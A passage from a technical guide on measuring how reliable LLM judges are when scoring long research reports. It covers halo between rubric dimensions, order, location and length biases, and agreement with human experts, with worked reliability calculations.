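Halo made the total score less reliable but raised alpha. Alpha counts whatever the dimensions share as signal, including the judge's general impression, and whatever is specific to one dimension as error. When the judge's errors on different dimensions are independent, alpha is too low because it counts a report's real strengths on particular dimensions as error. In this example, alpha equals the total's reliability when the errors correlate at 0.2 and is too high when they correlate more strongly.

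A high alpha does not guarantee accurate scores, even when the items are questions rather than dimensions. Feuer and colleagues calculated alpha for each criterion across the benchmark's questions and found values of about 0.90 or more for correctness, completeness and style. They used the same benchmark for all four judges, which makes the comparison fairer. But clustered errors can raise alpha, just as they can raise KR-20, and Zhu points out that the judge with the highest value may therefore not be the most accurate.

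A crossed study, in which several judges grade the same reports, provides an estimate of the error covariance. If judges A and B make independent errors, the covariance between A's accuracy scores and B's clarity scores comes from the reports. The covariance between A's accuracy scores and A's own clarity scores also includes A's halo. In the example, these covariances would be 0.5 and 0.7, so the error covariance is 0.2.

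This method can't detect halo that all the judges share. If factual errors lead every judge to lower its clarity score, that will also correlate judge A's accuracy scores with judge B's clarity scores, and the method will count the shared halo as universe variance. Detecting it requires the experiment with damaged reports.

Song and colleagues estimated such covariances for their Chinese exam, using stories and emails in place of dimensions. Human raters who overrated a student's stories tended to overrate the same student's emails, and the published figures imply an error correlation of about 0.5. With two raters and two texts of each kind, the combined score had an estimated reliability of 0.81. Ignoring the covariance would have raised this estimate only to 0.83, because most of the error in that study came from the choice of task. For the model raters, the same calculation gives an impossible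 correlation of 1.6, which shows how imprecise covariances estimated from 30 students can be.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to keep the criteria separate. The judges in the Arena-Hard study had this instruction, but their scores on most criteria still correlated above 0.93, so the instruction is not enough by itself.

Separate calls have stronger evidence. They also remove any interference from the other criteria, because each prompt contains only one. For the short texts that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the number of requests rose with the number of criteria, but the cost rose far less. With a 10,000-token report and five dimensions, separate calls take about 50,000 tokens of reading instead of 10,000. If rereading is discounted by 90%, the reading costs 1.4 times as much as it would in one call. The discount usually requires the report to come before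 the criterion in the prompt, so that all five prompts begin with the same text.

Switching to separate calls can change the level of the scores, as Feuer and colleagues found, so existing pass marks and severity corrections will need recalibrating. Separate calls also won't remove every shared error, because a report's general approach may lead the judge to overrate it in all five calls.

Adding judges, by contrast, averages out the differences between their general impressions. The next table applies the earlier formulas to the five-dimension example with correlated errors. It assumes that separate calls halve the error correlation, that different judges' errors are independent, and that reading accounts for all of the cost.

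| Scheme | Reading cost | Reliability of one dimension | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, all dimensions in one call | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| One judge, five separate calls | 5, or 1.4 with the discount | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Five judges, one dimension each | 5 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Five judges, all dimensions in one call each | 5 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

If all calls cost the same, having five judges score every dimension is better than dividing the dimensions among them or giving one judge five calls. With the rereading discount, separate calls are a cheap improvement, and a team could combine them with several judges. If the damaged-report experiment shows that all the judges have the same halo, averaging their scores won't reduce it, and separate calls are the more promising remedy.

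A team that runs its own open-weight judge could also retrain it. The researchers who studied rubric interference trained models to give the same verdicts on a full list of criteria as they had given on each criterion separately. This needs no human labels. On ResearchQA, the share of texts on which all of Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched between the two methods rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, the share for Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%. The training requires access to the model's weights and several powerful processors, and it can't make the judge more accurate than its separate verdicts already were.

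### When to withhold the sub-scores

Readers may compare a report's sub-scores and conclude, for example, that it is strong on coverage but weak on reasoning. Such comparisons need more precision than a total does. In the five-dimension example with independent errors, the difference between two sub-scores has a universe variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, so its reliability is only 0.50. The two sub-scores would have to differ by about two points, or twice the standard deviation of quality on a single dimension, for the difference to be clearly more than noise.

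Readers will also tend to notice the largest gap between a report's scores. Five dimensions form ten pairs, and among reports that are equally good on all five, more than a quarter would show at least one two-point gap by chance. Averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors would halve the standard error and raise the reliability of a difference to 0.80.

Halo can preserve the differences between a report's scores on each dimension or shrink them. If a judge's good impression adds one point to every score, the differences stay the same. In the example, errors correlated at 0.4 raise the reliability of a difference from 0.50 to 0.63. But an overall impression can pull the scores together. A report that deserves 9 for coverage and 3 for accuracy might get 7 and 5, which keeps the average at 6 but hides most of a serious weakness. If every judge does this, the scores will be perfectly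 repeatable, and only expert scores or damaged reports will reveal the problem.

In 2008, Shelby Haberman proposed that educational tests report a sub-score only if it predicts the true score on that dimension better than the total does. In the example with independent errors, the accuracy score explains 67% of the variance in reports' universe scores for accuracy and the total explains 51%, so the sub-score is worth reporting. If the universe scores for the different dimensions correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total would explain 83% and would be a better guide to accuracy than the accuracy score. The two are about equally good at a correlation of 0.7.

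A single call to one judge often gives sub-scores too imprecise to interpret. The reliability of a single model's score on one text, calculated from the published components for the Chinese exam, was 0.22 to 0.40 for task completion, delivery and language use, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for a human rater's score.

A team should therefore not publish a profile if the total predicts the dimensions better, if typical gaps between scores are smaller than their error, or if damaging one quality changes the other scores nearly as much. In the first two cases, adding judges may solve the problem, or the team can merge dimensions that are hard to tell apart. In the consulting benchmark, for example, data integrity and correct execution could become a single correctness score. If damaging one quality lowers every score, merging is not enough, because even the total would count the same fault several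 times. The team would then do better to publish the specific errors the judge found, after someone has checked them against the report.

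## Effects of order, location and length in long documents

A judge's scores can also depend on the position of the material it reads. People often use "position bias" for several different problems of this kind, and often group length effects with them, but each needs its own test.

| Effect | What varies | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate order | Which of two reports comes first | Show every pair in both orders |
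| Criterion and option order | Where a criterion or a score description stands in the prompt | Rotate the list |
| Location | Where in the report a flaw lies | Plant the same flaw in several places |
| Length | How long the report is | Compare the judge with experts on short and long reports |

The first two effects come from the prompt, so a team can average them out by varying it. Rearranging the prompt does not remove the effects of location and length, which are properties of the report.

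### Which report comes first

In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues had judges compare pairs of creative texts (about 3,500 tokens each on average) and pairs of medical reviews (about 4,800), once in each order. The table shows how often a judge chose the text in the same position both times, contradicting itself about which text was better.

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
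| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half the pairs, so GPT-5.2's rate of 55.6% on medical reviews could mean that its choices on most pairs were close to random. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 78.7% is too high for random choice and suggests a real bias toward one position.

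Counting which position the judge favours helps separate the two explanations, because random choices would split about evenly. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives such counts for news summaries. Among the 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order, it consistently chose the summary in second position 794 times and the one in first position once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced. It had 142 such pairs, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first.

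Newer judges depend much less on the order of answers, at least when the answers are short. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They measured how many verdicts changed when the answers were swapped, then subtracted the share that changed when the same prompt was repeated (about 9% for Claude Haiku 5.5), as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for prompt wording. After this subtraction, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

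The improvement may not hold for long reports, since Chen and colleagues used longer texts but older judges. It also doesn't hold for every new kind of judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. For all eight, swapping the order changed 8 to 24 more verdicts per 100 than noise alone would. Every prompt told the models to ignore the order, so that instruction is not enough to prevent the effect.

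Order matters most when two texts are about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this with six small judges that compared school reading passages and student essays. A judge's consistency when the order was swapped also poorly predicted how accurately it ranked the texts overall. Reports from strong research systems are often close in quality, so even a good judge may often contradict itself when their order is swapped. Judging each pair in both orders and counting a contradiction as a tie stops either report from benefiting from its position, but doubles the number of judgments.

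### Where a criterion or score stands in the prompt

A judge that reads one report at a time can still be affected by the order in which the possible scores are listed. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5 so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by order would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose every position close to 20% of the time.

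When a judge scores several criteria in one call, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The test kept the set of criteria the same, so it separates the effect of order from the other kinds of rubric interference described under halo.

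Averaging scores over different orders improves correlation with human ratings more than averaging repeats of one order. When judges chose the most probable output at each step, ten repeats of one order gave only 8% of the improvement that ten different orders gave. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

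Xu and colleagues also found that using the standard order instead of the average over ten orders changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes may come from ties, because a single order gives whole-number scores that often tie, while an average over ten orders can separate responses that are almost equally good.

Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on its preference for certain positions, but adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Scoring each dimension in a separate call removes criterion order, although the order of the score descriptions still needs rotating. The study tested six open-weight models as judges and did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

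### Where the flaw lies

Researchers plant errors in known places to test whether a judge reads the middle of a report as carefully as the ends. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) took answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two versions of each, one with a false or harmful statement inserted and the other with a similar but harmless statement at the same point. The judge had to prefer the harmless version. Because both versions had an insertion, the judge could not succeed just by noticing an interruption.

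GPT-4o missed more errors in the middle of an answer than near the beginning or end, and its accuracy generally fell as answers grew longer. A Skywork reward model, a classifier that returns only a single score, was most accurate when the error was near the end, and length affected its accuracy much less. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pairs used to train such classifiers differ mostly in their later parts. They tested only these two models, both from 2024.

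He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in Chinese financial documents, typically several thousand words long. They compared detection in the beginning, middle and final parts. These are the results for five of the nine set-ups.

| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.67% | 13.07% | 20.63% |
| Qwen3-14B, without thinking | 9.32% | 12.01% | 16.75% |
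| Qwen3-8B | 13.04% | 9.19% | 16.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00% | 0.00% | 13.70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.55% | 11.06% | 3.56% |

He et al. conclude that errors in the middle are hardest to find. The middle had the lowest score in six of the nine set-ups, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did best there. The comparison also doesn't isolate location, because different places contained different errors. If the middle sections had more calculation errors, which the models rarely found, errors there would seem harder to find even if location had no effect.

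A stricter test moves the same altered sentence to different positions. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) altered a sentence from a Wikipedia article by reversing its meaning, swapping a name, or exchanging "and" and "or". The sentence was placed among up to 18 others, and seven models scored the similarity of the original and altered passages from 0 to 100. When the surrounding text came from the same article, GPT-4o deducted up to 5.3 points more for a change in the first half of the passage than in the second, and Gemma 4 up to 6.0. The difference was about one point or less for the other five models, which were three GPT-5.6 models, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

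The effect also depended on the prompt. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the score bands, Gemma 4's 6.0-point difference fell to 0.9. A team would therefore have to repeat a location test after changing its rubric.

Question-answering results also suggest that newer models are less sensitive to location. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer in one of 20 English documents and varied that document's position. Accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. But finding a stated fact is easier than noticing that an argument is weak, and the passages Aksoy and colleagues used were at most 19 sentences long. The late-2026 models still need testing with flaws planted in full-length reports.

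### How length affects accuracy and scores

Length can make a judge less accurate, or make it systematically generous or harsh. Chen and colleagues studied accuracy by dividing each dataset into four groups by text length. They used Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 as judges, without rubrics or reference answers.

The effect of length on judges' accuracy varied across the sets of texts. Accuracy generally fell with length on one set of research reports, on scientific surveys and on long chains of reasoning. On the other set of research reports, all four judges did better on the second-shortest group than on the shortest or longest. Accuracy did not fall with length on creative texts, and on medical reviews it rose for some judges and fell for others. So even for research reports, a team can't assume that a judge will do worse on longer ones.

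In a study by He and colleagues, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, fell from about 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words. However, the short documents were mainly research reports and the long ones included company bylaws and prospectuses, so the kind of document changed along with the length.

Recent model judges do not always reward length. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers without adding useful content. All five language models from 2026 switched away from the padded answer in at least 5 in 100 cases beyond what noise would explain, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reward padding. Some of these switches may be sound judgement, since padding makes an answer less clear.

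With real reports, a correlation between length and score isn't enough to show bias, because a longer report may cover more. Kishore instead regresses the gap between the judge's score and the human average on length:

judge's score − human average = a + b × z

Here z is the report's length in standard deviations from the average. The intercept a is the judge's offset for a report of average length, and the slope b is the extra credit the judge gives, compared with people, for each additional standard deviation of length. A negative slope would support Fan and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-4o penalises very long reports.

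In Kishore's simulated data, the slope was 0.23 points on the 0–5 scale per standard deviation of length, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.32. Human scores also rose with length, but the correlation was weaker (0.38, against 0.56 for the models). At that slope, a system whose reports were two standard deviations longer than another's would gain nearly half a point that people would not have given it.

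In R, the regression takes one line:

```
lm(judge - human ~ scale(length) + system, data = anchors)
```

The term `system` gives each research system its own average gap. Without it, a judge that favors one system's style would appear to reward length if that system also wrote long reports. Fitting the model both with and without `system` is worthwhile, because the version with it uses only differences in length between reports by the same system.

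A small anchor set can miss a length effect. If the gaps between judge and expert scores vary by about one point around the fitted line, the slope has a standard error of about 0.18 with 30 reports, so an effect of 0.23 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 120 reports, the standard error is about 0.09. The regression also can't detect a preference for longer reports that the experts share with the judge. Padding some reports and grading both versions would test for that.

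### Why a constant order goes unnoticed

If the order never changes, a biased judge can look perfect, as in the earlier version of JudgeSense. Repeating the runs would not expose the bias, and neither would adding other judges with the same preference.

The same thing can happen less visibly when a judge scores one report at a time. If the prompt always lists accuracy last, the order is a hidden fixed condition. If this order lowers every report's score equally, it changes the overall average but not Eρ² or Φ. When it affects some reports more than others, the differences become part of σ²(p), the variance that counts as signal.

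For example, suppose true differences between reports have a variance of 1.0, the effect of order on particular reports has a variance of 0.2, and other grading errors have a variance of 0.4. If these effects are unrelated, a study with one order would find

Eρ² = (1.0 + 0.2) / (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.75

A study that varied the order would correctly count the 0.2 as error, and a score from a single order would have

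Eρ² = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.63

The constant order therefore makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Adding runs or prompt wordings would not reveal the problem if the criteria stayed in the same order. Location effects can inflate the signal in the same way, as the reward for length did in Kishore's simulation.

### A design that varies order and location

A team can test criterion order and location together. For example, it could start with 20 reports and a rubric with three dimensions, with all three scored in one call.

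1. Write a self-contained error for each report that a judge can recognise without the sources, such as a wrong date for a well-known treaty. Write a correct twin of the same sentence.
2. Insert the false sentence near the beginning, in the middle or near the end, and do the same with the correct one. This makes six versions of each report.
3. Have an expert confirm that the sentence fits in all three places and that the error should cost the same in each. An error in the summary may deserve a larger penalty because more people will read it.
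4. Use three orders of the dimensions, so that each dimension comes first, second and third once.
5. Have four judges grade every version twice in each order.

The total is 20 × 6 × 3 × 4 × 2, or 2,880 calls. At 10,000 tokens per report, the judges read about 29 million tokens. A team using pairwise judging would instead show the judges the correct and false versions together, in both orders.

The correct versions serve as control copies, as in the halo experiment, to reveal how often the judge flags defects that aren't there. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a judge that found the planted defect in all 126 altered clinical notes but also flagged 28 of 40 clean ones.

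The planted error must again be noticeable, so a small pilot is worthwhile to check this. *DREAM* (2026) planted circular arguments and unsupported claims in research reports on ten questions. The standard DeepResearch Bench scores fell by only about 9% on average, and the flawed report often scored higher than the sound one.

The analysis uses the scores of the correct versions to study order. To study location, it subtracts the score of each false version from the score of the matching correct version, which gives the number of points lost because of the error.

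| Term | Calculated from | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| Order, σ²(o) | Correct versions | A dimension's place in the prompt shifts its score on all reports |
| Report by order, σ²(po) | Correct versions | Changing the order changes the ranking of the reports |
| Judge by order, σ²(jo) | Correct versions | Judges react differently to the order |
| Location, σ²(l) | Points lost | The same error costs more in some places |
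| Report by location, σ²(pl) | Points lost | The most costly place differs between reports |
| Judge by location, σ²(jl) | Points lost | The most costly place differs between judges |
| Location by order, σ²(lo) | Points lost | The order of the dimensions changes where errors cost most |

The D-study formulas can include the order terms directly. When scores are averaged over n_o orders, order effects add σ²(po)/n_o to the relative error variance and [σ²(po) + σ²(o)]/n_o to the absolute error variance, along with smaller terms for interactions with judges. Three orders and three places are too few to estimate the variances precisely, so the team should also publish the averages.

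These are invented accuracy scores out of 10 for one of the judges, averaged over the 20 reports and both runs. The correct versions scored about the same wherever the sentence appeared, so the table combines them.

| Version | Accuracy first in the prompt | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Error near the beginning | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
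| Error in the middle | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Error near the end | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

In the top row, the same correct reports score 0.6 points higher when accuracy comes first than when it comes third. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point across reports, each such comparison has a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22, so the effect of order is probably real. A team that always listed accuracy third would score correct reports at 7.0 instead of 7.3 and would have no sign that anything was wrong.

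The last column shows the effect of location. The error lowers the score by 2.0 points near the beginning (7.3 − 5.3), 0.8 in the middle and 1.5 near the end. The difference of 1.2 points between the beginning and the middle is more than five standard errors, so this judge gives much less weight to errors in the middle.

The remaining cells show whether order and location interact. An error in the middle lowers the score by 0.9 points when accuracy comes first (7.6 − 6.7) and by 0.6 when it comes third (7.0 − 6.4). The 0.3-point difference is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

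Rotating the order of the dimensions would address the order effect, but the judge would still give too little weight to errors in the middle of a report. Another judge would help only if it gave those errors more weight, which the team could check using the judge-by-location term and the other judges' averages. If no other judge does, the team could have the current judge check accuracy one section at a time, then repeat the experiment to see whether the gap closes.

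The experiment compares detection at different places in a report, but its rates would probably overstate how many errors the judge detects in real reports. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a checking system for answers drawn from databases. Its judge-based checks withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. To learn how many errors its judge misses, a team should therefore also have experts mark the natural errors in a sample of reports and record their locations.

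## Comparing model judges with human experts

Varying the judges, wordings and orders shows how repeatable the scores are. A team has to compare the scores with experts' own to find out whether they measure what experts value. Testing companies have made such comparisons for essay-scoring programs for decades, so they already have a standard for them.

### The standard for essay-scoring programs

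In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL and GRE exams, set out conditions for accepting a scoring program:

- Its quadratically weighted kappa and its Pearson correlation with human scores are both at least 0.70.
- Its agreement with human raters is no more than 0.10 below their agreement with each other.
- Its average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, or within 0.10 for any subgroup of test-takers.

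At a correlation of 0.70, the program's scores account for about half the variance in the human scores. The second condition matters when human raters agree closely. For example, if their scores correlate at 0.90, a program that correlates with them at 0.75 meets the first condition but fails the second. The third condition tests for differences in severity. Sunkavalli's essay judges would fail the standard, because none correlated above 0.56 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores averaged about one standard deviation below the human scores.

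For research reports, the natural subgroups are the systems that wrote them. A judge can match the experts' overall average while scoring one system 0.3 standard deviations too high and another 0.3 too low, which would distort any comparison between the two.

A judge can meet all these conditions and still share a bias with the experts. Suppose quality contributes a variance of 0.7 to both the judge's and an expert's scores, a shared liking for long reports contributes 0.5, and independent errors contribute 0.4 to each. The correlation between their scores is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. Scores from two experts who share this liking would also correlate at 0.75, and the judge's average score could equal the experts', so the judge would still meet the conditions. Among reports of equal length, the correlation would be only 0.7/1.1, or 0.64. A team should therefore also calculate agreement within groups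 of reports of similar length.

### Low accuracy on LongJudgeBench

LongJudgeBench found that model judges match experts poorly on long texts. Chen and colleagues tested eight models in four set-ups: with the prompt alone, a rubric, a reference text or answer, or both a rubric and a reference. For most of the datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs of texts that the judge puts in the same order as the experts. Accuracy averaged 0.56 over the 32 combinations of model and set-up. The best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.67, and only 12 exceeded 0.60.

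The next table averages the published results for the eight models.

| Texts | Prompt alone | With rubric | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| RealDeepResearch reports | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Medical reviews, insight | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
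| Creative writing | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Long chains of reasoning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Adding a rubric doesn't always bring a model judge closer to the experts. It improved agreement a lot on one set of research reports but reduced it on the content of surveys and on medical reviews. References helped most with chains of reasoning, where the judge mainly has to check whether the final answer matches the reference.

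Chen and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 0.5, which is too high when judges score reports one at a time. If the judge gives two reports the same score and the experts don't, the pair counts as an error. A judge that ties 20% of the pairs that experts score differently, and guesses on the rest, would have an accuracy of 0.40. Failed calls, such as refusals and prompts that were too long, also count as errors.

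This scoring rule can change which judge looks better. On the RealDeepResearch reports, GPT-4o-mini with the prompt alone had an accuracy of 0.35, apparently worse than guessing, yet its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the experts' scores. GPT-5.2 with references had a higher accuracy (0.51) but a lower rank correlation (0.22). Ties are less likely to explain the results for the medical reviews and creative texts, because the judges compared those directly.

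Some of the errors are still serious. Qwen3-Max gave the chemistry report 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. Chen and colleagues also describe a report on how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method of sending data that Anthropic had recently released. The report ran to about 14,000 tokens and mostly explained a different Anthropic streaming feature. Qwen3-Max treated the two features as the same and gave the report 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. In both cases, the judge gave a high score to a long, orderly report that largely missed the question.

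### Studies that found close agreement

Three other studies of research reports found judges agreeing with experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

In *DEER*, five model judges graded 45 reports, and two experts in the relevant field rated each report. The researchers gave the judges more help in stages. The last stage added guidance on what an adequate report on each topic should contain, which one expert wrote and another checked.

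| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Pairs in the same order as experts | Agreement between judges (single-judge ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and report | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Also the dimensions | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Also 101 rubric items | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Also expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Two experts, for comparison | 0.81 | 0.79 | – |

With the guidance, the judges' correlation of 0.73 meets the essay standard and is 0.08 below the experts' own. For one judge and 45 reports, however, the 95% interval around 0.73 is about 0.56 to 0.84, so it is far from certain that the judges meet the standard. The detailed rubric items brought no measurable improvement, which suggests that the judges were limited more by missing subject knowledge than by missing instructions. Naming the dimensions made the judges agree more with the experts on pairs but less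 with one another, so agreement between judges would have been a poor guide to which prompt was better.

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro with three financial analysts who each had about ten years' experience. All six gave yes-or-no verdicts on 4,052 checklist items for financial reports. The average kappa was 0.69 between a model and an analyst and 0.62 between two analysts.

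The paper also reports 98.67% agreement, but only for the 71% of items on which the three models were unanimous and the three analysts were too. That leaves out the hard items, on which the models or the analysts disagreed among themselves. Across all items, the models' majority verdict matched the analysts' 90.4% of the time, which is a fairer summary.

Luan and colleagues then built the final benchmark without experts. They started with 14,450 items and kept only those on which the three models agreed for all ten reports on the same question. They then removed items that did not distinguish between the reports, which left 2,600, or 18%. The remaining items are easy to apply consistently, but they may leave out much of what an analyst cares about, and the filter would keep any item that all three models get wrong in the same way.

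*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower verdicts. Each checklist item asks whether a report covers a particular link between two Wikipedia topics. For a report on the history of dungeon games, one item is about the creator of *Hack* trying to rebuild the earlier game *Rogue* from memory. Two annotators independently labelled each of 3,695 items without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with a kappa of 0.84. A third annotator settled disagreements. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 against the human labels. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for covered and uncovered items.

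The judges' scores depended on how many verdicts were possible. When "partially satisfied" was a separate verdict, Gemini's macro-F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.81 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.87 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues kept Gemini and the two-way scoring because they did best on these labels. A combination chosen this way usually does slightly worse on new material, so 0.89 is probably a little high.

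Three experts also rated 72 reports for overall quality. Counting the items that the judge marked as covered gave scores whose rank correlation with the experts' average ratings was 0.60. A formula that gave credit for covering many research directions and for following each one in depth raised the correlation to 0.83, using the same verdicts. The way a rubric adds up its items can therefore cause some of the disagreement between a judge's total and an expert's rating.

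### Why the results differ

The judges in the more favourable studies mostly had an easier task, since it is usually clearer whether a report mentions a fact than whether it is better than another report. They also had more help. DRBench Pro's items state the required knowledge, and the judges in *DEER* received expert guidance, without which their correlation was only 0.64. Better models are probably not the main reason for the better results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than several of the models that did badly on LongJudgeBench.

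The experts in these studies also judged different things. For RealDeepResearch, they scored logical structure, presentation and bias. Presentation included how well the text and visual elements worked together, and some prompts were designed to produce reports with hidden logical flaws. Both are harder to assess than the coverage of listed facts, and a judge that reads for content could easily miss problems with either.

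In other studies, high agreement comes from a weak test. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that five annotators accepted 97.5% of a model judge's assessments. They read ten research reports along with the judge's scores and reasons on 254 criteria, and marked each assessment "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They saw the judge's answer before forming their own, which tends to pull people towards it. A reader who would have given a 6 might also accept an 8 as reasonable, especially if it came with a fluent explanation.

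The published counts also suggest that the annotators agreed on which assessments were wrong hardly more often than chance. They rejected 32 of 1,270 assessments, spread over 29 criteria, and on nearly all of those criteria only one of the five annotators objected. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to several raters, would be between 0.02 and 0.07, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Shi and colleagues report 0.95 for a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which stays high when nearly every answer is the same. The low rejection rate could mean that the judge was excellent or that the annotators approved most things they read. To find out which, a team that uses this kind of review could change some of the scores by three or four points beforehand and count how many of the altered scores the reviewers reject.

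Caution is also needed when a judge has been tuned on the same reports used to compare it with experts. Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports, then rewrote the judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to the experts' averages for those reports. The remaining difference on quality was 0.72 points, and it is likely to be larger on new reports.

It is also hard to tell whether GPT-4o's average error of 0.72 points is small. If the experts' scores are roughly normally distributed, a judge that gave every report the mean of those scores would be off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. That error would be smaller than GPT-4o's if the standard deviation were below 0.9 points.

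Fan and colleagues' second test is stronger. They generated three new reports for each of the 120 questions, and the judge ranked all three in the experts' order 61% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. But the test reused the same questions, so prompts that suited those topics would still have had an advantage.

### Correcting for unreliable experts

Experts disagree, so even a judge that measured quality perfectly would not match them perfectly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to allow for this. If two experts' scores correlate at r_EE and their errors are independent, then

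highest possible correlation with one expert = √r_EE

corrected correlation = r_JE / √r_EE

where r_JE is the judge's correlation with one expert. The corrected value estimates how well the judge's scores would correlate with the average of a very large number of similar experts.

For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa behaves much like a correlation as long as the raters say "yes" about equally often. In the study by Luan and colleagues, the analysts' kappa of 0.62 therefore implies a ceiling of about 0.79. The models' kappa of 0.69 is higher than the analysts', so they match a typical analyst better than another analyst would, probably because their verdicts are less noisy. It is still below the ceiling, with a corrected value of 0.88, so the models don't fully reproduce the view that the analysts share. The models also fall just short of the essay standard's 0.70, but a fixed threshold is awkward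 to apply here because the analysts don't reach it either.

The correction depends on whether the researchers compared the judge with one expert or with an average of several experts. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.57 and a judge's scores correlate with expert scores at 0.59.

| The judge's scores are compared with | What another expert would get | What a perfect judge would get | Corrected value for a judge at 0.59 |
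|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The average of two experts | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| The average of three experts | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.59 with a single expert's scores is as good as another expert would achieve, though still well below the ceiling, but the same correlation with the average of several experts' scores is worse than another expert would achieve. Comparing a judge's correlation with an average to the correlation between two experts therefore makes the judge look better than it is.

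For *DEER*, the corrected correlation is about 0.81 if the 0.73 refers to single experts and 0.77 if it refers to their average. The judges' scores therefore share about 60% to 65% of the variance in the experts' common view.

The same reasoning applies to the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order. If the scores are normally distributed with correlation r, this share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Chen and colleagues quote an agreement of 68.4% between the three experts who scored the DeepResearch Bench reports. If this is the share of pairs on which two experts agree, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. A perfect judge would then match the average of the three experts on about 85% of pairs, and a fourth expert would match it on about 73%. With a rubric, the eight judges ranged from 69% to 72%. An accuracy of 0.71 is therefore nearly what a fourth expert would achieve,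 even though it looks mediocre on a scale from 0 to 1.

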